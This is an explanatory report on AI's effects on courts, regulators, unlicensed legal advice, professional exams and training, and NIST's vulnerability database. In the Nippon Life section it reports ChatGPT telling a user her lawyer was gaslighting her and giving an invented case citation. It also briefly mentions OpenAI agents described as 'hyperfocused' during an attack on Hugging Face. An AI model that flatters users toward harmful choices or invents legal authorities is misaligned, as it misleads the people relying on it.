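A win rate can also understate how often lawsuits get plaintiffs what they want. In Vermont, self-represented cases rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in fiscal 2024, nearly all from immigrants asking a judge to make the government decide their overdue applications. Shah and Levy found an online guide whose author had drafted such a suit with Microsoft's chatbot and paid a lawyer $150 to check it. If the government decides the application after being sued, the applicant has what they wanted and can drop the case without a judgment.

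### How courts have responded

Some judges have restricted individual litigants. In November a Florida appeals court ruled that a disbarred lawyer with a fraud conviction could not represent himself in his case after he "flooded" the trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). A month earlier Susan Griffin, a judge on British Columbia's highest court, warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to irrelevant AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). Such orders can stop a prolific litigant, but they will do little about the wider increase, because 79% of the AI-flagged complaints in Cohen-Sasson's sample came from plaintiffs who had not previously appeared in the sample.

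*Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three Florida judges criticised a family lawyer for using AI to produce "frivolous, scattershot arguments".

Courts also punish people who cite cases that AI has invented. The penalties have grown because milder ones did not deter people, according to *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a study of tools that detect such citations. Self-represented litigants can easily make this mistake, since they often do not know that AI can invent cases and cannot afford the databases lawyers use to check them. New York holds everyone who signs a court document responsible for it, whether or not they have a lawyer. A model rule that judges there may adopt requires self-represented people who use AI to review the result as a lawyer would, according to *From Process to Evidence* (2026).

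The federal court for northern Texas requires a disclosure on the first page of any filing prepared with AI, while New York's state courts discourage such requirements, according to the R Street Institute's *Due Processing*. A judge can learn from the disclosure that someone used AI, but not whether the citations are real. Disclosures will also become less useful for choosing which filings to check as more filings include them.

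To help litigants avoid mistakes, Stanford University (2026) is working with the Los Angeles County Superior Court to test AI that flags errors in eviction cases, along with clearer notices and referrals to legal help for tenants. The researchers plan real-world trials, which could show whether catching errors early also saves the court work. Shah and Levy suggest a larger change, moving the simplest cases to magistrate judges or a new lower court. The next section covers how far a chatbot may legally go in advising these litigants.

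### Complaints against professionals

Complaining to a professional regulator is even easier than suing, since the person complaining usually pays no fee and needs no legal argument. Atkinson (2026), in *Growing Risks for Regulators in the Age of AI*, writes that UK regulators are receiving more and longer complaints, often written with AI and full of irrelevant legal material. She is a lawyer who investigates cases for the regulators of dentists, architects and teachers, so she is well placed to notice a change. But she gives no figures and calls the evidence on volume anecdotal, because recent complaint numbers were not yet out. Her account therefore doesn't show how large the rise is or how much of it comes from AI.

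Staff must read even a baseless complaint before they can reject it. If a regulator received 20% more complaints and each took 50% longer to read, total reading time would rise by 80% (1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8). Atkinson proposes a word limit on first submissions, after which staff could ask for more detail. In this example, a limit could return the reading time per complaint to its earlier level, so the total would rise by only 20%. It would not reduce the number of complaints, and people could use a chatbot to shorten theirs to the limit in seconds.

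She also suggests using AI to sort complaints and raising the threshold for an investigation. A higher threshold would save the most time but carries the most risk for patients and clients. Regulators that judge complaints by how convincing they sound could overlook serious harm that a frightened patient describes badly, and investigate a trivial grievance that someone wrote up well with a chatbot.

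## AI legal advice and lawyers' exclusive right to practise

Anyone may write their own lawsuit, with or without a chatbot, but in the United States a friend who wrote it for them without a law licence would usually be breaking the law. The insurer Nippon Life has accused OpenAI of practising law without a licence, and a federal court in Chicago must now consider whether the same rule applies to ChatGPT. New York legislators have considered banning chatbots from giving legal advice, while Texas and Colorado have taken steps to allow it. In England and Wales, where nobody needs a licence to give legal advice, the regulator has authorised a law firm that does its work through AI.

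### What only lawyers may do

Each US state defines the practice of law for itself, usually in broad terms. In its complaint against OpenAI, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) quotes Illinois case law under which practising law includes preparing court papers and legal documents of every kind, and "all advice to clients" on legal matters. Utah's rule covers anyone who informs, advises or drafts documents for another person by applying the law to that person's circumstances. Breaking it can be a crime, and a person harmed by unauthorised practice can sue.

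These rules were not always so strict. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, notes that an 1842 law in New Hampshire let every citizen over 21 practise law. Illinois was stricter. In 1841 its supreme court rejected a document signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, reasoning that the licensing law protected clients from incompetent "pretenders". Later in the century lawyers began to lose work to companies, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services.

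England and Wales instead reserve six particular activities: appearing in court, conducting litigation, preparing certain property documents, applying for probate, notarial work and administering oaths. Anyone may give legal advice, provided they do not pretend to be a solicitor or barrister. A chatbot's advice to a tenant on recovering a deposit may therefore count as practising law in Utah, but it is not a reserved activity in England.

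### When information becomes advice

American states try to let anyone provide legal information by separating it from legal advice. In Utah, anyone may explain possible rights, remedies and strategies in general terms, but only a licensed person may give specific advice about someone else's situation.

The distinction between legal information and legal advice works well for a leaflet, whose author knows nothing about the reader. A leaflet might explain that landlords must return a deposit within a certain time. A tenant using a chatbot can say when she moved out and how much she is owed, then ask whether she can sue. Any useful answer applies the law to her facts. If the chatbot refused, she could ask what "a tenant" could do in the same circumstances and get much the same answer as general information, with no more protection from a wrong answer.

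Older software has the same problem. The Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026), a set of papers from a committee on legal reform, notes that tax software applies the law to a customer's finances and fills in a document, which some states' definitions of legal practice would cover. Nobody proposes to prosecute the makers of tax software. Legal technology companies often protect themselves with a notice that their product does not give legal advice, but a letter written for one tenant's dispute is not general information, even with such a notice.

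### Garfield.Law and its solicitors

In spring 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law to provide legal services through AI. The firm helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, according to Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*. It needed authorisation because conducting litigation is a reserved activity.

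The software collects the facts from the client, drafts a letter or court document, and sends it to the client to check. It can guide a claim up to trial but takes no step without the client's approval. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *SRA approves first AI-driven law firm* adds that the system may not propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing it. The SRA also checked how the firm would protect confidential information, avoid conflicts of interest and review the quality of its work. It required closer oversight of the first claims.

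Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance. A client who loses a claim because the software missed a deadline can therefore complain about a named solicitor, and there is an insurer to pay compensation. Client approval is a weaker safeguard, since a builder chasing an unpaid invoice may not notice a legal mistake in the letter. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* put the team at about 15 people, including four solicitors and a barrister. The team could read every document while the firm was small, but would have to check only samples if it handled tens of thousands of claims.

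Approval took eight months, and founder Philip Young told the Law Gazette that the regulator had given him "a grilling". The SRA expected Garfield to be the first of many such firms. If it examined each one as closely, a rush of applications could strain its capacity to check them. Its *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* now lists Garfield for five of the six reserved activities, including probate work and speaking in court, which is far more than a debt recovery service needs. The listing confirms only that the firm has permission to work. To show how well it works, the SRA would have to publish figures such as the share of debts recovered and the errors that solicitors caught.

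According to Legal Era, Garfield says it does not advise clients on the merits of their cases. A client who wants to know whether a claim is worth bringing can ask ChatGPT instead, which has no solicitor or insurer behind it. English law thus closely supervises the routine paperwork while letting anyone offer the harder judgement about whether to bring a claim.

### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

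Nippon Life's suit arose from a disability insurance claim. Graciela Dela Torre sued the insurer in 2022 after it stopped her benefits. In January 2024 she settled, giving up all further claims in return for a payment. A year later she told her lawyer she wanted to reopen the case, and he replied that she could not. According to the complaint, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it answered yes. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case.

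The judge denied the motion in February 2025, finding that second thoughts were "not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". Dela Torre then added Nippon to a new lawsuit against two other companies. The complaint attributes nearly 90 further filings across the two cases to ChatGPT. One filing cites *Carr v. Gateway*, but the reference leads to other cases in the law reports. When Nippon's lawyers asked ChatGPT about *Carr v. Gateway*, it gave the same false reference.

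Nippon sued OpenAI on 4 March 2026, accusing it of practising law without a licence, interfering with a settlement and assisting an abuse of the courts. Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. In May OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT cannot practise law because it is a tool, not a person. The suit was still pending in October, and the court had not ruled on that request.

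OpenAI also argues that software which predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent that Nippon's other claims require. Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the software and is responsible for it. It has also cited OpenAI's account of the July attack on Hugging Face, in which the company described its agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. Kalish thinks OpenAI wants it both ways, because it promotes ChatGPT as a help to people without lawyers while denying that it can give legal advice. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since a book of legal forms can help people without practising law, but ChatGPT does more than such a book when it reads a lawyer's letter and tells the client that the lawyer is manipulating her.

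Nippon bases its licensing claim on an Illinois law from the 1800s that forbids unlicensed persons to practise law. Kalish considers the 1917 ban on corporations practising law the obvious fit, but Nippon did not invoke it. The judge could therefore reject the licensing claim without deciding whether the corporate ban applies to chatbots.

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the other two claims are more promising because a court could accept them without deciding whether AI can practise law. On this view, Nippon would only need to show that OpenAI's system foreseeably produced meritless filings that harmed someone. But under the Illinois test set out in the complaint, interference with a contract requires the defendant to know of the contract and intentionally induce the breach. By Nippon's own account, Dela Torre wanted to challenge the settlement four days before she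 showed ChatGPT her lawyer's reply. OpenAI can argue that it only helped her do what she had already decided to do, although Nippon can respond that a lawyer's refusal would have stopped most people.

The suit is also an odd test of a law meant to protect clients, because the client's opponent brought it. In a court filing, Dela Torre has described ChatGPT as a tool for people like her. If its advice was bad, she lost her lawyers and a year or more of effort because of it, but nothing Nippon wins will compensate her.

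### New York's bill

A New York bill, S7263, would have given people like Dela Torre their own right to sue for damages. The original text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), prohibited a chatbot from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlawful practice if an unlicensed person gave it. It covered law, medicine and more than a dozen other professions. A company could not escape liability by telling users they were talking to a machine.

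The bill passed a Senate committee 6–0 in February 2026, StateScoop reported, but drew criticism for its breadth. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argued that the bill was presented as a ban on impersonation but reached far beyond that, and left courts to guess where information ended and professional practice began. In the New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026), the association's AI committee backed the bill, whose original list of professions included interior design, but wanted legislators to proceed one profession at a time, starting where the danger to the public was greatest.

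New York State senators rewrote the bill on 26 May. The amended text forbids a company to knowingly let its chatbot impersonate a licensed professional, real or fictitious. Only the attorney general could enforce the rule, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and a company would not be liable if a user deliberately got around its safeguards. The tenant with the missing deposit could have sued over wrong advice about her claim under the first version. Under the amended one, the chatbot could give her that advice as long as it did not pose as a lawyer. If it did pose as one, she could only report it to the attorney general.

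Neither version became law before legislators went home in early June. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that the Senate bill returned to the Rules Committee on 5 June, while the Assembly's version was awaiting a final vote. The two-year session ends with 2026, so without further action the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill in January 2027.

### States that make room for legal software

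In the 1990s, Texas exempted software from its lawyer-licensing law if the software clearly states that it is not a substitute for a lawyer's advice, according to ABA Journal's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law*. Legislators passed the exemption while Parsons Technology was appealing a ruling that it had broken the law by selling legal forms with instructions. The exemption does not require a lawyer to check the product. Its wording seems broad enough to cover a chatbot, although the legislators who wrote it were thinking of forms on a disk.

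In September 2025, Colorado adopted a three-year policy of not prosecuting providers of AI legal tools if they meet certain conditions. A lawyer must supervise the tool or check its quality, and the provider must explain its privacy practices and disclose that it is not a lawyer. The policy excludes matters such as imprisonment and child custody. It does not change the law, and the Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel's *Understanding Practice of Law Issue* (2026) warns that these providers "could be engaged in the unauthorized practice of law". A company that meets every condition therefore still depends on the regulator choosing not to prosecute.

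Utah may go further. In August 2026 a Utah Supreme Court committee drafted an exemption for AI tools that warn users that the tool is not a lawyer, the conversation is not confidential, and the answers may be wrong. The draft leaves open whether a human lawyer must also be involved, as in Colorado. The court has not adopted the draft.

The committee's proposal follows a disappointing experiment. In 2020 the court opened a regulatory sandbox for legal services, separate from the one that later covered AI prescriptions. Two full-time employees and a volunteer board that met monthly examined the applicants. They authorised one company to work with little or no involvement by lawyers, but it never launched. A few years later, developers released capable chatbots to the public without asking the court for permission.

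### AI and lawyers on the same tasks

Vals AI, which evaluates AI products, published two comparisons of these products with lawyers in 2025. For the first, in February, law firms supplied questions and reference answers, and Vals used an AI model to grade the responses. The best product scored about 95% on questions about documents, compared with 70% for the lawyers, and 77% on summaries, compared with 50% for the lawyers. The lawyers did better at reviewing changes to contracts, scoring about 80% to the best product's 65%.

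In October Vals set 200 legal research questions for ChatGPT, three specialist products and a group of lawyers who could use any source except generative AI. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The score combined accuracy with the quality of the sources and how well the answer suited its reader. The smallest gap, five points, could be due to chance on a 200-question test, but all four products scored higher than the lawyers. The models have since improved, so these results probably understate what current AI can do.

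The tests, however, start after someone has identified the legal question and gathered the right documents, which is much of a lawyer's work. Clients often leave out the most important fact or ask about something else. Dela Torre asked whether her lawyer was gaslighting her, not whether a court could set aside a settlement she had signed. A chatbot that would have answered the legal question well could still do harm by telling her what she hoped to hear about her lawyer. The Oxford experiment on medical advice found a similar gap, with the models naming the condition far more often than the people using them did. A comparable test for law would give ordinary people a dispute and a chatbot, and have lawyers judge what they did next.

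### Protection, access and lawyers' self-interest

Besides being subject to discipline and liability, lawyers must keep their clients' secrets, which courts normally cannot force either lawyer or client to reveal. Chatbot users have less protection. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney–client privilege did not cover a defendant's conversations with Claude because Claude is not a lawyer. Other courts have let people without lawyers keep their AI-assisted preparation private under a separate rule, so users cannot be sure in advance whether their conversations will be protected. If a user tells a chatbot a damaging fact to get better advice, the other side may be able to obtain it.

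But IAALS's *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies*, from a legal reform institute at the University of Denver, states that the "vast majority" of low- and middle-income Americans cannot get affordable legal help when they need it. A tenant owed $1,500 will rarely find a lawyer who can profitably take the case. If AI advice were banned, she would have to rely on a search engine or give up the money. Sateesh Nori, a legal services lawyer in New York, told the Utah committee that tools his organisation built to help tenants recover deposits and report bad housing might have to shut down under New York's proposed restrictions. The National Center for State Courts' *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* describes inconsistent state rules as a barrier to such tools.

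Lawyers also have an interest in limiting competition. Legal scholars cited by the Utah committee found that reports of unauthorised practice come more often from lawyers than from consumers. One economist observed much the same of licensed trades in Illinois in the 1950s. This pattern is a reason to distrust the complaints, but it does not prove that unlicensed advice is harmless. An opposing lawyer will immediately spot a bad argument that a client may never recognise as bad, even after losing because of it.

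Support for cheap legal advice is also partly self-interested. A warning label costs a software company almost nothing and, under a rule like Texas's, removes the threat of prosecution. Utah's draft would still let customers sue for harm, but the committee concedes that many could not afford to. The tenant who could not pay a lawyer to recover $1,500 could not pay one to sue an AI company for that amount either. Compulsory insurance and a simple complaints process, like those that cover Garfield's clients, would help her more than the right to sue, and a state could require both without reserving legal advice for lawyers.

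## Professional exams and the training of new professionals

The solicitors responsible for Garfield's letters first had to pass exams and then work under more experienced lawyers. AI affects both stages. A candidate with a hidden phone can get good answers to many exam questions in seconds, and firms can give AI the routine work that trainees used to learn from. In March 2026 the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a professional body with about 530,000 students, ended most of its at-home exams. There is less evidence about the effect on training, and the best-known study followed doctors for only three months after they began using AI.

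### What employers learn from a pass

A licensing exam separates candidates who are at least minimally competent from those who could harm the public, according to the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026). No exam does this perfectly. Suppose a share q of the candidates are competent and pass with probability a, while the rest pass with probability b. The share of competent people among those who pass is then

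qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

Suppose half the candidates in an exam are competent, and 90% of the competent candidates pass but only 10% of the others. Then 90% of the people who pass are competent. If one in five of the weaker candidates cheats with AI and is certain to pass, the weaker group's pass rate rises from 10% to 28% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), and the competent share of those who pass falls to 76%. Employers cannot tell which of the people who passed had cheated. People cheated before AI too, but they usually needed a stolen paper or a friend who knew the subject.

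A pass also becomes less informative even when nobody cheats, because most exams test what a person can do alone, while more and more of the job is giving work to an AI system and checking the result. A trainee who can calculate a tax bill by hand may still miss that the AI used last year's rates. The exam keeps some value, because a person who knows no tax law could hardly check the bill.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured a similar loss in job applications on Freelancer.com, where freelancers send written proposals to clients. They scored how closely each proposal was tailored to the job. Before chatbots, clients paid noticeably more for freelancers with well-tailored proposals, since tailoring took effort and was a sign of ability. After chatbots arrived, clients stopped paying extra for it.

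Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written proposals revealed nothing about ability. Clients hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often than before chatbots, and the least able fifth 14% more often. The real effect may be smaller, because real proposals may still reveal something. An exam in a supervised hall should lose less of its value as evidence of ability than a cover letter does, with an exam at home somewhere in between.

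### ACCA's return to exam halls

ACCA introduced remote exams during the pandemic. In November 2025 it stopped selling remote places for its on-demand exams, and from March 2026 it moved its fixed-session exams to centres as well. Students in countries without a centre can still sit exams at home. ACCA's *Withdrawal of remotely invigilated exams* attributes the change to concern about security "as technology evolves", without naming AI. But Helen Brand, ACCA's chief executive, told the Financial Times that technology, led by AI tools, had pushed cheating to a "tipping point", according to City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears*. A student told the Financial Times that candidates photographed the questions and gave them to an AI, according to Semafor's *Accountancy exams go in-person as AI cheating soars* (2025).

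Accountants had cheated on exams long before this. In 2022 the audit firm EY agreed to pay $100 million over US regulators' claims that its staff had cheated on accounting exams and that the firm had misled investigators. ACCA's notice includes no figures on cheating, so outsiders cannot tell how much AI has increased it.

The change affected far fewer people than the full 530,000 students. ACCA (2025) reported that students took 2,550 of the 35,150 on-demand exams in its June 2025 results remotely, or about 7%. If the share was the same for the 128,651 session exams, the new rule would move about 9,300 more exams into centres at a sitting of that size. The rule is hard on some students. One faced a 280-mile round trip for each exam, according to PQ magazine's *ACCA withdrawal of remote invigilated exams makes the national newspapers!* (2025), and others complained that Devon and Cornwall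 had no centre.

Some students said they would watch whether pass rates fell once everyone sat the exams in a hall. The table shows a simple average across the 11 papers that students take in fixed sessions. The December and March figures and the June 2026 figure are based on results from ACCA (2026). The September results are in Umesh (2026), *ACCA releases September 2026 exam results*.

| Sitting | Remote exams | Average pass rate |
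|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Widely available | 46.7% |
| December 2025 | Widely available | 46.5% |
| March 2026 | Only where there is no centre | 47.2% |
| June 2026 | Only where there is no centre | 46.9% |
| September 2026 | Only where there is no centre | 47.5% |

Pass rates did not fall, but this is weak evidence that cheating was rare. Suppose 7% of exams were remote, and a fifth of those candidates cheated, which raised their pass rate from 47% to 100%. Stopping them would lower the overall pass rate by only about 0.7 percentage points (0.07 × 0.2 × 53). The average rose by that much between December and March anyway. ACCA could learn more by comparing how the same students did at home and later in a centre. The rule does not seem to have driven many students away, since students completed 6% more session exams in June 2026 than a year earlier.

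Holding exams in person does not prevent all cheating with AI. In November the man who came first in South Korea's tax accountant exam admitted that he had photographed the questions with a miniature camera, sent them to an AI and read the answers on a smartphone. He had missed one of 160 questions in the first round, and people online became suspicious of his scores, according to IANS's *Top scorer in tax accountant exam turns himself in over AI-assisted cheating* (2026). Someone who used the same method but deliberately got 40 questions wrong would probably not have attracted attention.

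### California's AI-drafted bar questions

In California, the examiners themselves used AI. The State Bar, which licenses the state's lawyers, was running out of money for admissions and wanted to cut costs by letting people take the bar exam from home. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which had supplied its multiple-choice questions, does not allow remote exams, so in August 2024 the State Bar hired Kaplan, a test-preparation company, to write new questions for the February 2025 exam. The NCBE may spend up to three years on a question.

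By October, the State Bar's staff had noticed that the new questions did not cover some legal topics. They asked ACS Ventures, the firm that handled the exam's statistics, to fill the gaps, and it drafted questions with publicly available AI tools. The staff did not tell the State Bar's executive director or its board about this. Nobody still at the State Bar could tell the California State Auditor who had made the decision.

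ACS Ventures used AI to draft 29 of the exam's 200 multiple-choice questions. The State Bar disclosed this in April 2025, two months after the exam. Mary Basick, an assistant dean at the University of California, Irvine School of Law, called the use of AI by non-lawyers "just unbelievable". The State Bar replied that it had confidence in the questions.

ACS Ventures' own analysis gave some support to the critics:

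| Source of questions | Number | Flagged for poor performance | Removed from scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Ventures, using AI | 29 | 45% | 21% |
| Kaplan | 117 | 16% | 15% |
| Earlier exam for first-year law students | 54 | 15% | 11% |

The firm flagged questions that were too easy or too hard, had answer options hardly anyone chose, or failed to separate strong candidates from weak ones, so a flagged question did not necessarily get the law wrong. The AI questions tended to be easier than the rest. The gap in flagged questions is too large to be plausibly due to chance, though the gap in removals could be. AI may not be the only cause, because ACS Ventures wrote these questions late, to cover topics that others had missed, and its specialists were statisticians rather than lawyers.

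The checks on the questions were also poor, whoever had written them, and AI let the State Bar produce questions faster than it could check them. The NCBE uses 14 subject experts, two for each area of law, while the State Bar used one for all areas. That expert did not review 23 of the questions that candidates were given. Panels of lawyers and law teachers examined all 200 questions without knowing their source, but found fault with only 17 of the 29 that the State Bar later removed. Twelve days before the exam, the expert began a final review and found six questions that might be legally wrong, but the State Bar had already printed the papers.

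Most of the damage, however, was unrelated to AI. More than half of the candidates who answered a survey said their computers had crashed or frozen during the exam. To compensate, the State Bar and the state's supreme court lowered the pass mark, estimated scores for missing answers and marked essays more generously. These adjustments raised the pass rate from an estimated 36% to 65.3%, allowing about 1,240 more of the 4,231 candidates to pass. Clients cannot know which of these would have passed a working exam. In February 2026, with the disruption over, 30.8% passed, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Nears Its Next Exam Decision* (2026).

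The exam cost $5.1 million, more than the roughly $4.4 million the State Bar had expected to pay for two exams, and refunds and fee waivers reduced its revenue by at least another $4 million. Law360's *$1.35M Class Deal Reached Over Botched Calif. Bar Exam* reports that candidates have since agreed to a $1.35 million settlement with the company that ran the exam. The State Bar of California (2026) accepted all the auditor's recommendations but disputed some of the findings. Its staff now need the board's approval before using AI to draft exam questions.

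### Doctors who lost the AI's help

An exam records what someone could do on one day, and skills can fade afterwards. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a decline at four Polish clinics. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks possible adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) on the doctor's screen. The doctors then used it for some patients and not for others, depending on the date.

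In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The drop was six percentage points, though it could plausibly be anything from 1.6 to 10.5. The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the AI's marks search less carefully without them.

That explanation is plausible, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out others. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas whether or not they had lost any skill. Even when using AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, below the rate before they had any AI. Fading skill could have lowered the detection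 rates both with and without AI, but so could heavier workloads or healthier patients.

Three months is also a short time for doctors to lose a skill they built over years. A better test would randomly assign some doctors to work with AI and others without it for a year, then compare how both groups perform without it. Its results would still be weak evidence about trainees, who may never develop the skill.

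### Why firms may train too few people

Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, argues that a whole profession could lose expertise even if every firm acts sensibly. The title refers to Garrett Hardin's 1968 account of herders who share a pasture. Each herder keeps the full profit from an extra cow, while the damage to the grass falls on everyone. In Lovett's version, the pasture is the supply of experts. A firm that gives junior work to AI keeps all the savings and can still hire experienced people whom other firms have trained.

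Suppose it costs a law firm $60,000 more to train a junior than to give the work to AI, and the junior will eventually be worth $150,000 more than her pay to whoever employs her. Training her is worthwhile for the profession. But if there is only a one-in-three chance that she stays, the firm expects to gain $50,000, which is less than the extra cost of training her, so it uses AI instead. If every firm does the same, there will be no newly trained lawyers to hire.

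The shortage of experts would take years to appear. If training takes ten years and experts then work for 30, halving the intake of juniors today would not change the number of experts for a decade. After that, the number would fall each year by about 1.7% of the original total. Meanwhile, the existing experts would continue to catch the AI's mistakes, and firms would have little reason to worry.

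Lovett acknowledges that the argument depends on AI continuing to need expert supervision. If AI becomes reliable enough to work alone, a profession can manage with fewer experts. The argument also applies mainly to work that AI can do and that novices learn on the job. Lovett expects nursing and the building trades to be less vulnerable because people learn them largely through hands-on work.

Economists also object, following Gary Becker, that trainees may accept lower pay while they learn skills they can take elsewhere, which reduces the firm's costs. In the example, training would become profitable again if the junior took $15,000 less. But a graduate with debts may be unable to afford that, and if AI does the junior work well enough, even a low-paid trainee may cost more than her work is worth. Governments can also pay for training, as the US government does for many hospital doctors.

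Lovett predicts the loss of expertise but does not claim that anyone has observed it yet. Dominski and colleagues found a fall in the number of workers under 30, which fits the prediction, but firms may also be cutting back for ordinary economic reasons. Professions that require supervised experience would notice a problem first. ACCA, for example, requires three years of relevant work as well as the exams, so a student who passes every exam but cannot find a junior job does not qualify.

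### Whether AI can teach instead

AI might replace some of the training it takes away. In a randomised trial, Fazlollahi and colleagues (2022) had 70 Canadian medical students practise removing a brain tumour on a simulator. Students who got feedback from an AI tutor ended with higher skill scores than those taught remotely by a human expert. However, software produced those scores, and the tutor had coached students on similar measures. Experts who rated the students' overall performance found no clear difference between the groups.

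The effect of AI on training depends largely on whether it helps people learn or does the task for them. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested both with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice problems than a control group with only notes and textbooks, but 17% worse on a later exam without the chatbot. Another group used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help instead of answers. They did 127% better than the control group in practice and about the same in the exam.

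Studies of adults at work have found similar results. Lovett describes an experiment by Wiles and colleagues (2024) in which people performed much better on a new skill while they had AI, but lost all of that advantage without it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use AI were not significantly faster, and averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who could not. Participants who asked the AI to explain things did better than those who had it write the code, but they chose their own approach, so they may simply have been keener to learn.

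A firm could have its juniors attempt each task first and then use AI to explain their mistakes. That takes longer than letting AI do the work, and the firm pays for the extra hours even if those juniors later leave for a competitor.

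## The US database of software flaws

Programmers don't need to pass an exam or hold a licence, and many of their mistakes are found only after people have installed the software. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs a public list of security flaws called the National Vulnerability Database, which organisations use to decide what to fix first. NIST aimed to analyse every entry until April 2026, when it dropped that goal because entries were arriving faster than its staff could handle them. AI has since helped push the number of entries for 2026 past 100,000, more than twice the 2025 figure. But the backlog began in early 2024, about two years before maintainers noticed that AI had become good at finding real flaws.

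### From discovery to repair

The process usually starts with the people who maintain the software. One example is curl, a free program that moves data over the internet. In *The pressure* (2026), its founder, Daniel Stenberg, says it has perhaps 30 billion installations, including copies in phones, cars and televisions.

A researcher who finds a flaw in curl reports it privately to a security team, which had seven members in 2025. The team tests the claim, which can take from hours to several days, and dismisses most reports, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). If the flaw is real, the team rates its severity, writes a patch and publishes a description. It also assigns a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, a public identifier that lets everyone refer to the same flaw.

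The entry reaches NIST's database within about an hour, as Poireault (2026) explains in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*. NIST's analysts then add a severity score and the affected products and versions, so an organisation can match new flaws to the software it runs. A school district might fix a severe flaw in its pupil records system that night and leave a minor one in a label printer until the holidays. NIST cannot order anyone to fix anything, so the database is useful only if its entries are complete and timely.

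### What NIST stopped doing

NIST (2026) announced on 15 April that it would still list every flaw but would give priority to three groups. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes them:

- flaws that attackers have already used, according to a catalogue kept by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
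- flaws in "critical software", as a 2021 executive order defines it.

NIST moved its whole backlog from before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". This shortened the queue only because NIST stopped promising to analyse those entries, though it may return to them as resources allow. None of them was in CISA's catalogue, because NIST had always analysed the flaws listed there first.

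NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score to flaws that the submitting organisation had already scored. If a company scores a flaw in its own product, customers no longer get a second score from NIST by default.

Anyone can email NIST to request an analysis. But without the missing product details, the school district would probably not learn that a flaw affected its records system, so it would not know to ask. NIST concedes that its criteria "may not catch every potentially high-impact CVE". Such omissions are probably most common for specialised software that no federal agency uses.

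### Checking NIST's figures

NIST analysed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But about 48,170 new entries arrived that year, about 6,000 more than it analysed, so it made no progress on the backlog.

The agency also says that submissions "increased 263%" between 2020 and 2025, which does not fit the yearly counts. The Stack (2021), a technology news site, counted 19,249 entries for 2020. The 2025 total is about 2.5 times that, an increase of about 150%. A 263% increase would have required nearly 70,000 entries in 2025. NIST probably divided one year by the other, got 2.63, and reported the ratio as a 263% increase. If so, the real increase was about 163%. Submissions can differ from published entries, but this difference would explain the gap only if more than 20,000 submissions in 2025 never became entries. CISA repeated the 263% figure in September.

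The increase in 2026 is larger than experts expected. In February an international association of security teams forecast about 50,000 new entries for the year, and a Cisco engineer forecast 70,135. By 13 November the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on a German site about AI. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, listed 97,664 the next morning.

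VulnCheck's count works out at about 316 new entries a day, of which NIST could analyse about 115 at its 2025 pace. If NIST still tried to analyse everything, its backlog would grow by about 200 entries a day, like the queue in the example at the start.

### A backlog older than the AI surge

NIST began to fall behind in February 2024. In updates on its *National Vulnerability Database* page that year, it blamed a growing amount of software and "a change in interagency support", without saying whether it had lost money, staff or both. In May it hired a contractor and expected to clear the backlog by the end of the fiscal year in September.

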